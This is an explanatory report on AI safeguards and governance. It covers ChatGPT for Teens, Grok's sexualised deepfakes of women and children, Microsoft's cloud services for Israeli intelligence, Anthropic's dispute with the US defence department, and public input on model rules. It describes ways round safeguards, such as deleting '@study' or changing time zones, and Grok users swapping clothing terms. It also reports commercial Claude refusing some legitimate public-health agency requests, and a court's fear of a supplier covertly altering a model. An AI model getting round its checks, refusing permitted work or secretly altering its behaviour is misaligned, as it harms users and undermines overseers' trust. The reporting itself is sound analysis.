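Testers could bypass Study Hours by deleting "@study" from the start of a message, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment. OpenAI told Fried that this was intentional and that it had made the feature flexible after consulting teenagers and education experts. That flexibility is reasonable for a 17-year-old, but parents who set a schedule may expect ChatGPT to enforce it. Quiet Hours were stricter, though a teenager could bypass them by changing the time zone on their device.

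Finally, testers opened several accounts as 19-year-olds and wrote about puberty, middle school and needing lifts from their parents. Some told ChatGPT that they were 13, and it acknowledged this in its replies. OpenAI did not move any of the accounts to ChatGPT for Teens during the seven-day test. OpenAI says a prediction can take twice that long, so the system might have identified them later. Still, the test shows that a child can tell ChatGPT their age and go a week without getting the full protections.

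The Institute also acknowledged that it did not measure how far its graders agreed, and that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), although its severe rating hardly suggests that the funding softened its judgement.

### Privacy, less careful services and lost support

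Age limits reduce everyone's privacy, because OpenAI has to analyse adults' behaviour to find the children among them. Checking every user's identity document would be more accurate, but it would involve collecting much more sensitive data and would exclude people without documents. Estimating age first and asking for proof only in disputed cases is a sensible compromise, provided that the company deletes the proof afterwards. Character.AI's bankruptcy is a reason to require that deletion by law and not only in a privacy policy.

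Minors may also leave for services with weaker protections, and Character.AI's ban gives them a stronger reason to do so than ChatGPT's restrictions do. Common Sense Media (2026) found that xAI's chatbot Grok was poor at identifying under-18s and often produced sexual and violent material. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) rates one of the most popular AI therapy apps an unacceptable risk, though it also describes a safer design. These findings don't show how many teenagers have moved to such services. Applying the same rules to all AI chat and therapy services would address the problem better than asking a careful company to relax its own.

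The loss of support is a harder objection to answer. Three in four teenagers use AI for companionship, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), and an isolated child may have only a character to confide in. Character.AI's month of notice gave such children little time to find someone else. ChatGPT for Teens at least still answers them, and it now urges them more often to talk to an adult.

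But the adult at home may be the danger. One of the Institute's fictional teenagers, a suicidal 14-year-old, wrote that her abusive father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The Institute counted the lack of an alert as a failure, although she would have needed help from someone outside the family.

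## Grok: sexualised images of real people and limits set after the harm

Companies set age limits mainly to protect a chatbot's users, but the misuse of the chatbot Grok in the winter of 2025–26 harmed other people. Users of the social network X had Grok turn posted photographs of women and children into sexualised images without permission, and Grok's account published the results on X. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok and also owned X at the time (SpaceX has since bought xAI).

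### From an edit button to the first limits

Journalists reported in May 2025 that users were getting Grok to replace women's clothes with bikinis or lingerie, so xAI had a clear warning seven months before the surge in sexualised images. In late December, Musk announced a feature that let X users edit any posted image with one click. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) dates the surge from 29 December.

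Musk drew more attention to the feature on 31 December by sharing a Grok image of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before he shared it and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

At the start of January, a user discovered that Grok was also making sexualised images of children. According to The Decoder's *Grok's image editing tool generated sexualized images of children*, xAI acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and said it was "urgently fixing them". On 2 January, Musk posted that he couldn't stop laughing at a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini. The same day, French ministers reported the sexualised images to prosecutors.

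X at first focused on users and did not change the feature. The company said it removed illegal content and suspended accounts, and that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), X stopped Grok's account from making images for users who did not pay. The number of images fell sharply. A fee deters casual users, and payment details may help the police identify an offender. But subscribers could still make images, and everyone else could still use X's edit button or Grok's separate app and website.

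On 14 January, 16 days after the surge began, X announced that Grok's account would no longer produce "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis" for any user. OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering ChatGPT update in about five days by restoring the old version. X could similarly have removed the edit button, which was only days old, while it built a better safeguard.

### How well the limits worked

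Journalists soon found gaps in the new limits. In the week after the announcement, Conger and colleagues found that Grok did not respond to most requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and website still let users make sexual content in private. CBS News reported in late January that people could still use Grok to undress others without their consent.

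A rule about clothing is a poor substitute for a rule about consent, but a model can't determine consent from a photograph. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people when users said outright that the subjects had not agreed, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The difficulty of determining consent therefore doesn't fully explain the failures.

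X was also slow to remove the images Grok had posted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in one research sample were still accessible on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, people could sometimes still open the image through its direct URL.

In March xAI restricted image generation in the app and on the website to subscribers. Three months later, Wired found dozens of sexualised images and videos that users had made with Grok, some of them photorealistic (InternetUA, *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI*, 2026). They showed celebrities and at least one politician, the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Some of the material became unavailable after Wired asked about it, which suggests that the companies' monitoring had missed it.

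These tests show that Grok's limits sometimes failed, but not how often, because the journalists were looking for failures and could not see how many requests Grok refused. The controls seem to have become stricter. In September, PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk, az X-re átnevezett Twitteren még mindig vannak* reported that X had tightened its controls on Grok but was still not removing all the child abuse material that users posted themselves.

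### Counting the images

Three outside groups measured the surge. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, published the first count on 5 January in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, published theirs on 22 January.

| Source | Images examined | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
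| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, chosen at random | 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised, or 3.0 million of 4.6 million; 0.5% were sexualised images of children, or about 23,000 |

The Center's method is the easiest to check. Its researchers used an AI tool to look for photorealistic sexualised images and found 12,995 in the sample. They used another AI-assisted process to look for children, then confirmed by eye that the person was clearly under 18, which left 101 images. Each image in the sample represents about 231 in the full set, so they estimated that the full set contained roughly 23,000 such images of children.

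Chance matters little for the larger figure. With 20,000 images, random sampling could shift the estimate of 3.0 million by only about 30,000 either way. It matters more for the children, because the estimate depends on so few images:

95% range = (101 ± 1.96 × √101) × 231 ≈ 19,000 to 28,000

Errors by the AI tool could have a larger effect. The Center reports an F1 score of 95%, which combines the tool's precision with its recall, the share of sexualised images that it finds:

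F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If precision and recall are equal, false positives and false negatives cancel out and the total is right. But an F1 score of 95% could also come from a hypothetical precision of 91% and recall of 99.4%, and the true total would then be about 2.7 million. If those two figures were swapped, it would be about 3.3 million.

The definition probably matters most. The Center counted any photorealistic person in underwear or swimwear, and it did not examine the prompts or the original photographs. Its total is therefore not a count of victims, since it includes pictures of people who had consented, pictures that were already sexualised and pictures of people who do not exist. Conger and colleagues counted only images of women, which partly explains their lower figure.

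*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the estimated 23,000 images of children as child sexual abuse material, but the Center's category was broader than that legal term. However, the Center probably left out many older teenagers because it counted only people who were clearly under 18.

Even the lowest total is very large. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite.

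### What nobody outside could count

Outsiders could measure this misuse because Grok's account replied to users in public. The New York Times got its data from an analytics company that collects posts from X. By contrast, only OpenAI can estimate how many ChatGPT users are in distress, and only Anthropic knows how many accounts it has investigated.

Nobody could make a similar count for Grok's app and website. AI Forensics analysed about 800 recovered items and judged that almost 10% were photorealistic and showed very young people in sexual activity. This material is much worse than most of what researchers counted on X. But the items were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common such material was.

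The January limits made this blind spot more important because, if some users moved from public replies to the private app, the number of visible images would fall more than the total.

Access to the public data isn't guaranteed either. Marsh, head of tech research at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the group's research on non-consensual sexual images. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over how it had collected data from X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

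### Routes of complaint for the people pictured

The people in the images included influencers, musicians, actresses and ordinary users of X. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* points out that the offenders needed only ordinary photos posted online. On 5 January, one woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under a post with a sexualised image of herself.

A person shown in one of these images could report the post to X, but that meant relying on the company whose product had made the image. In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. This requirement took effect only in May 2026, four months after the surge.

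People could also go to the police if the image was illegal. Irish police had 244 investigations open by 3 March, about half of them into child sexual abuse material. Images of adults in bikinis are harder to prosecute because many laws cover only nudity or sexual acts. Canadian MPs amended a bill in the spring to cover "nearly nude" images, but voted down a proposal to include other sexualised or humiliating pictures, such as those that add blood or bruises.

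Some victims went to court. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January over fake images of her. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March, and the British MP Jess Asato in June. In September a survivor of child sexual abuse alleged that Grok had used photographs of her to generate new illegal images (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*). Lawsuits can bring compensation and force companies to disclose records, but they are slow and expensive.

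All these routes begin after the image exists and require the victim to know about it. If somebody alters a person's picture in the private app, that person may never find out and has to rely on xAI to detect the misuse and report it properly.

A man in Wyoming allegedly used Grok to make more than 7,000 sexual images from one photograph of his stepdaughter, taken when she was 11. Plaintiffs suing xAI say the company sent a tip to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children but attached only the original, innocent photograph, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). They also say xAI did not respond when investigators requested the generated images and the internet address that could have identified the man.

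The clearinghouse has also complained that xAI almost always leaves key information out of its reports, which makes more than 90% of them useless, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026).

### What regulators did

Governments in South-East Asia acted fastest, because they blocked Grok before completing any investigation.

| Place | Action in 2026 | Later position |
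|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January | Restored access on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January | Restored access on 23 January |
| Philippines | Blocked Grok on 16 January | Lifted the block on 21 January |
| Britain | Ofcom, the media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January; the data protection regulator followed on 3 February | Ofcom was deciding in October whether X had broken the law |
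| European Union | The European Commission announced an investigation on 26 January | Still open on 3 December |
| France | Investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February | Musk missed a hearing on 20 April; prosecutors said they would continue |
| Canada | The privacy commissioner investigated | Findings against xAI in June |
| California | The attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January | No published outcome found by early December |
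| Oregon and Virginia | Sued SpaceX in November | Newly filed |

The blocks gave xAI an immediate reason to negotiate. But Malaysia restored access after X announced new safeguards, and the Philippines did so after xAI promised to remove certain tools. The Philippines lifted its block a day before Conger and colleagues reported gaps in the safeguards. Malaysia and Indonesia lifted theirs after that report, giving up their leverage even though the gaps were already public.

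Malaysia's communications regulator said it was investigating people who had posted indecent images and would summon a representative of X, according to Fortune (2026). In Brazil, the lawmaker Erika Hilton reported X and Grok to prosecutors and asked for X's AI functions to be disabled during an investigation.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. When X announced its technical block, Ofcom (2026) called it "a welcome development" but continued investigating. In October it moved on to deciding whether X had met its duties. Ofcom had also found that some users could reach pornography on X without verifying their age. X fixed this, so Ofcom narrowed the rest of the case to illegal content and X's handling of complaints, which matters to people who appear in images they did not make.

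The British public cannot see X's reply to Ofcom's enquiries. Ofcom refused a freedom of information request for it, citing an exemption that applies regardless of the public interest in disclosure.

The European case depends partly on what X was supposed to monitor. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

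Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it in its risk assessment report. If a platform can leave out its newest and riskiest feature, the duty to assess risk achieves little. The Commission could settle this by defining which connected services a report must cover.

An EU ban on AI tools that "nudify" people took effect at the start of December. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule before it had enforced the existing one. But regulators can apply a specific ban without first arguing about the scope of a risk report. The ban will help only if they act faster than they have in this case.

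According to InternetUA, Canada's privacy commissioner made preliminary findings that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by failing to build in safeguards from the start. The commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new limits worked.

### Users' responsibility and the product's design

xAI's position is that the users who make illegal images are responsible for them. Its terms forbid undressing real people and sexualising children. In July 2026 it sued a user accused of making child sexual abuse material with Grok, and asked the court to make him cover what his victims' lawsuits cost the company. Its complaint says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the US clearinghouse, leading to at least 244 arrests.

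These numbers are evidence of enforcement, but they seem inconsistent with Musk's statement on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. If the clearinghouse's criticism applies to the 2026 reports, fewer than 7,400 of them were useful.

After Oregon and Virginia sued in November, xAI said that offenders had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and that it had acted promptly to tighten them. The Oregon attorney general, quoted by Dupré, said xAI treated the lack of safety measures as "a feature, not a bug". Virginia alleges that the company saw a chance to profit from weak safeguards, but no court has yet decided whether that is true.

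The events of January support the criticism of the design, whatever xAI's motives were. Users' intentions can't have changed enough in nine days to explain a fourteenfold rise in output. Editing now took one click, the results appeared in public, and the owner of the network promoted the trend. Output then fell sharply when X restricted the feature. The company's early admission of "lapses in safeguards" also fits poorly with the claim that users had to defeat its protections, although that claim may be fairer for misuse after the limits tightened.

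xAI also seems to have put few people on the problem. Vergnolle cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, according to which Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

Stricter design could have prevented many cases, though not all, since offenders can find other image tools. The Wyoming lawsuit alleges that the stepfather chose Grok because it was less restrictive than its rivals. Techdirt objects to xAI suing a user for something the company had enabled and Musk had publicly encouraged. Even if xAI wins, one man probably could not pay for much of the litigation. In May SpaceX told prospective investors that it had set aside $530 million for pending legal claims, including some about Grok.

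## Microsoft and Anthropic: limits on military and intelligence customers

xAI could at least suspend the people who made illegal images with Grok. A company has much less control over a government customer, which may use the product in secret and can retaliate if the company refuses a demand. Anthropic has banned state-linked spies from ordinary Claude accounts, but a defence ministry usually has a contract, and its supplier often cannot see what it does.

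In 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some services to the Israeli military after journalists reported that an intelligence unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls. In 2026 the US defence department cut off Anthropic after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude.

### Microsoft's first review and the stored phone calls

Israel's defence ministry buys software, AI services such as translation, and Azure cloud storage from Microsoft. During the war in Gaza, journalists and employees raised concerns that the Israeli military was using these products to target civilians. Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to investigate further. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that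 the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service.

Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. But those gaps do not explain what the review missed, because the recordings that journalists reported on soon afterward were stored on Microsoft's own servers.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation. +972 Magazine's article from the investigation, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. It reports that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls to Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. The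 unit's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, and it aimed to store "a million calls an hour" on Azure.

According to the leaked documents, the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands by July 2025, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio. The journalists could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, since dozens of army units bought Microsoft's cloud services. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

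Microsoft said it had been unaware of the surveillance. The unit's commander had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and Microsoft engineers then helped build a separate area within Azure for the unit. Microsoft said the meeting concerned cybersecurity and that Nadella attended for only ten minutes. An intelligence source said executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed the purpose, because the unit told them it had run out of space for audio files. Both accounts could be true if people in Israel knew things they did not tell headquarters.

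### Staff as critics and as sources

Employees had criticised the contracts well before August. In May an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference to accuse Microsoft of helping to kill Palestinians. In July, 60 investors with $80 million in shares asked the company to review how it monitored customers who misuse AI.

After the investigation appeared, members of No Azure for Apartheid, a worker-led campaign group, camped at Microsoft's headquarters. Seven people barricaded themselves in the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and police made 25 arrests in eight days, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Microsoft fires 2 employees arrested during pro-Palestine protest*. Microsoft fired four employees over the protests. Dawn reports that the company cited serious breaches of its policies and "significant safety concerns".

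A company can reasonably discipline people who occupy one of its offices. But it needs a safe way for employees to report misuse, particularly when it has promised not to read a customer's data. Microsoft staff were among the journalists' sources, and they may have known things that no automated monitor could have detected.

*Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that senior people at Microsoft worried that some of the Israeli staff had not been fully open about what they knew. It also reports that some staff in Tel Aviv felt torn between their duties to Microsoft and their support for the Israeli military. Several who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were reservists.

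### A second review without reading the recordings

On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate the journalists' allegations, with technical help from a consulting firm. Microsoft promises not to read customers' content in this kind of investigation, so nobody opened the ministry's files. Smith writes in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators relied on Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages.

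Such records can show how much storage a customer uses, where the servers are and which AI services it pays for. Employees' messages may show what they thought the storage was for. But invoices can't show whether a recorded person is a suspect or was chosen at random. The investigators found evidence that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands as well as AI services. Smith wrote that this supported "elements of" the Guardian's reporting, which is more cautious than saying that Microsoft had confirmed mass surveillance.

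On 25 September Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI services that the ministry had been using, and gave Israeli officials a chance to show that their use had complied with its terms. Suspending service on strong circumstantial evidence and leaving the customer to explain is a sensible approach when the supplier has promised not to read the customer's data.

The decision probably did little to stop the surveillance. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to Guardian extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft also kept its other business with the ministry. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups asked the company to suspend any work that contributed to serious abuses.

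The shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026) objects that the Guardian, rather than Microsoft's own checks, found the misuse. Smith largely conceded this, and thanked the newspaper for reporting information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Those commitments matter because hospitals and banks would hardly use Azure if Microsoft's staff could browse their files. Investigators in the second review also kept to the commitments but still found evidence, because they now had a precise allegation and knew what to look for in the company's own records.

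Microsoft finished the inquiry in June 2026 without changing its findings. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* promises stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews as circumstances change, and an anonymous channel for staff to report concerns about how customers use its technology. The company will also examine how it manages employees with security clearances from foreign governments. This could be important because such employees may know about a customer's misuse but be forbidden to tell headquarters.

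The Decoder criticised the summary for not mentioning that several managers had left Microsoft's Israeli business, including its head. In May the digital rights group EFF and four other organisations had asked Microsoft to publish the investigation's findings. The five-page summary includes little of the evidence, so outsiders cannot judge whether Microsoft should have acted sooner.

### Anthropic's two limits

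The US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was pleased with Claude before its dispute with Anthropic began. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In 2025 the department adopted Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic already gave the department more freedom than ordinary customers. By January 2026, its terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still prohibited two uses. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) describes these as mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human.

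Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued mainly that current models are too unreliable for weapons, though better ones might one day be acceptable. Anthropic offered to work with the department on reliability, but the department did not accept. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The US government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. A powerful model could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of each person's life, across the whole population.

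In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put similar wording in every contract for AI services. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, the department would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. It might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

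Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the defence department and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed in early March.

### What OpenAI and other suppliers accepted

Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. The January order required any company signing a new AI contract with the department to accept "any lawful use". OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the department's break with Anthropic.

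OpenAI's deal reportedly also included a "safety layer", which suggests technical controls as well as contractual ones. Amodei called it "safety theater" in a leaked staff memo, then apologised for the memo's tone. He was not a neutral judge, since he heads a rival company that had just lost the customer. A technical control could protect people better than a promise, but only if it runs on the military's systems and somebody outside the operation can see what it blocks.

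### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for telling military contractors to stop all business with the company.

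The evidence about sabotage was also weak. The department first warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it cannot access, alter or switch off a model once the model is on the department's systems, and the government did not dispute this. The department then argued that Anthropic might supply a corrupted update. It accepted that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models, but said it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found no good reason to expect sabotage from a company that had stated its objections openly and offered to help the department change supplier.

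The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached the opposite result on 25 September in a case about a 2018 procurement law, upholding the department's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent uses the department considered authorised. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the department's view of the risk.

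The judges applied different laws and also disagreed about how much evidence a government needs before it may treat a supplier as a threat. Nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned, so a fear of hidden changes is hard to disprove. This is a reason for the department to test every update, as it already does, and the reason applies equally to Anthropic's competitors.

After the September ruling, the department could keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review. The California ruling still rejected the wider ban on business with Anthropic. Other parts of the government had kept working with the company. Lin's order cites April news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Anthropic's Mythos model.

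### Who should decide

The department's best argument is that voters choose the president, Congress makes the laws, and courts can enforce them, whereas nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If each supplier adds its own conditions, a commander may have to consult several companies' policies before using software that the law permits.

The department's research chief, Emil Michael, also said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could call the company for permission to make an exception. A military has reason to worry if it must call a supplier for permission during an operation. But this objection applies mainly to case-by-case exceptions, and a fixed limit that both sides know in advance would avoid the problem. Anthropic's chief executive insisted in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that operational decisions belong to the military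 and that the two limits concerned only broad areas of use.

Anthropic's case is stronger on weapons than on surveillance. A developer has studied how its model fails, so its warning that the model is too unreliable to choose whom to kill deserves any buyer's attention. The department can run its own tests, though, and might reasonably disagree about a particular weapon. On surveillance, Anthropic can explain what its technology makes possible, but how much surveillance a democracy should allow is a political question that Congress should ideally decide.

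Until Congress does, a company may still decline to sell. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This is a good reply as long as other suppliers offer comparable models. If only one company had a model that could do some vital task, its refusal would be much closer to the veto Hegseth complained of.

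The government's freedom to choose another supplier also doesn't justify punishing the first one. Lin accepted that the department could stop using Claude for any lawful reason. But punishing a supplier may lead other companies to hide their doubts about a military use. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures could discourage open professional debate about dangerous uses.

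### Claude in the Maven system

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order, while the department was still allowed to use Claude. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

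Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June Amodei said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026). This fits the evidence in the California case. Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts or see the risk scores that a monitor in Claude Gov gives them.

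Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. It is therefore not established whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether Claude processed any information about it, or whether an officer who checked the target properly would have noticed the mistake.

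Even if Claude did contribute, the strike may not have broken either of Anthropic's limits. A system that suggests targets for a person to approve is not a fully autonomous weapon. But that approval protects civilians only if the person has time to check the target. A thousand strikes in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Many officers can work at once, so this pace doesn't prove that anyone rushed, but it shows why a limit should specify what human approval must involve.

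Asking how the military uses a product can also be risky for the supplier. The department said it distrusted Anthropic partly because an executive there had asked another contractor about Claude's use in an earlier operation. Scientific American reports that Anthropic denied the question was meant as disapproval, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use. If a supplier cannot see how the military uses its product and gets into trouble for asking, it has almost no way to learn of a breach.

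### Limits in a contract, in the model and in records

Lin's order describes Anthropic's two prohibitions as "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. A contract can make a customer's lawyers cautious and gives the supplier grounds to end the service, as Microsoft did. But if the customer breaks it in secret, the supplier may never find out.

A company can also build a limit into the model, by training it to refuse certain requests or by adding a classifier that blocks them. This works even when the company cannot see the conversation, but it can obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to arrange suitable access. A model also lacks the context to enforce some rules. If asked to identify vehicles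 in a photograph, it can't tell whether an officer will review the answer or a drone will fire based on it. Because the department fears hidden restrictions, a supplier should disclose any it builds in and let the customer test them.

Somebody other than the user can check a limit only if there are records to compare with the rule.

| Kind of limit | Example | How a breach could come to light |
|---|---|---|
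| In a contract | Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans | An admission, a leak or a press investigation |
| In the model | Commercial Claude's refusals to the public health agency | The model may block the request, but the supplier may not learn of it |
| Checkable through records | Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance, compared with its storage and payment records | An investigator finds use that does not fit the permitted purpose |

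Microsoft could check, imperfectly, whether the ministry obeyed its limit, because the ministry used Microsoft's servers and Microsoft billed it. Anthropic supplied a model for the department's own systems, so it had much less to examine. A contract could make up for this by requiring audits. Auditors with security clearances could inspect Claude Gov's risk scores and a sample of the prompts behind them, or compare when each target was proposed with when an officer approved it. They could then tell the supplier, without revealing secret material, whether the customer had kept to the terms.

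A government might refuse such a clause, and a supplier with many competitors could not easily insist on one. The auditors would also need to be independent of the commanders whose work they examined. In the United States they could report to a congressional committee, so that elected officials would do the checking instead of Anthropic.

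## Public input on the rules for ChatGPT and Claude

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public what their models should do. These exercises are a form of ethical review, the repeated examination of what a product should allow. Unlike a defence department, which can bargain with an AI company over its terms, ordinary users can only accept the company's rules or leave, and people harmed by other users have neither option.

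### Anthropic's experiment with public votes

Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of principles that it calls a constitution. In the method it used in 2023, a model criticised and revised its own answers according to the principles. Further training then rewarded the answers that a model judged to follow the principles most closely. Changing the constitution should therefore change how the trained model behaves.

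That year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write one. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Participants used Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on each other's. They cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. The researchers kept the statements with broad support across groups of like-minded voters, merged duplicates, and reworded the results as instructions for a model.

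About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

The researchers then trained one model on each constitution and compared the models. The one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, which covers traits such as age, religion and disability. The two models performed about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge, and people found them equally helpful and harmless.

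This is good evidence that a company can use rules from the public without making its model worse. But the researchers decided how much agreement a statement needed and how to word it, and the model remained an experiment. The clearest effect on a real product came in March 2024, when Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to the constitution for Claude 3.

### What OpenAI asked a thousand people

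OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had influenced some of its wording. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise that followed in August 2025, a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

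Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt, explained their ranking, and rated criteria for a good answer. They did not read the Model Spec.

To test whether these preferences matched the Model Spec, OpenAI gave the document to its GPT-5 Thinking model and told it to rank the same answers by the rules. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Four answers form six pairs. If OpenAI counted agreement by pairs, the model and a typical participant ordered about five of the six the same way, compared with an average of three for a random ranking.

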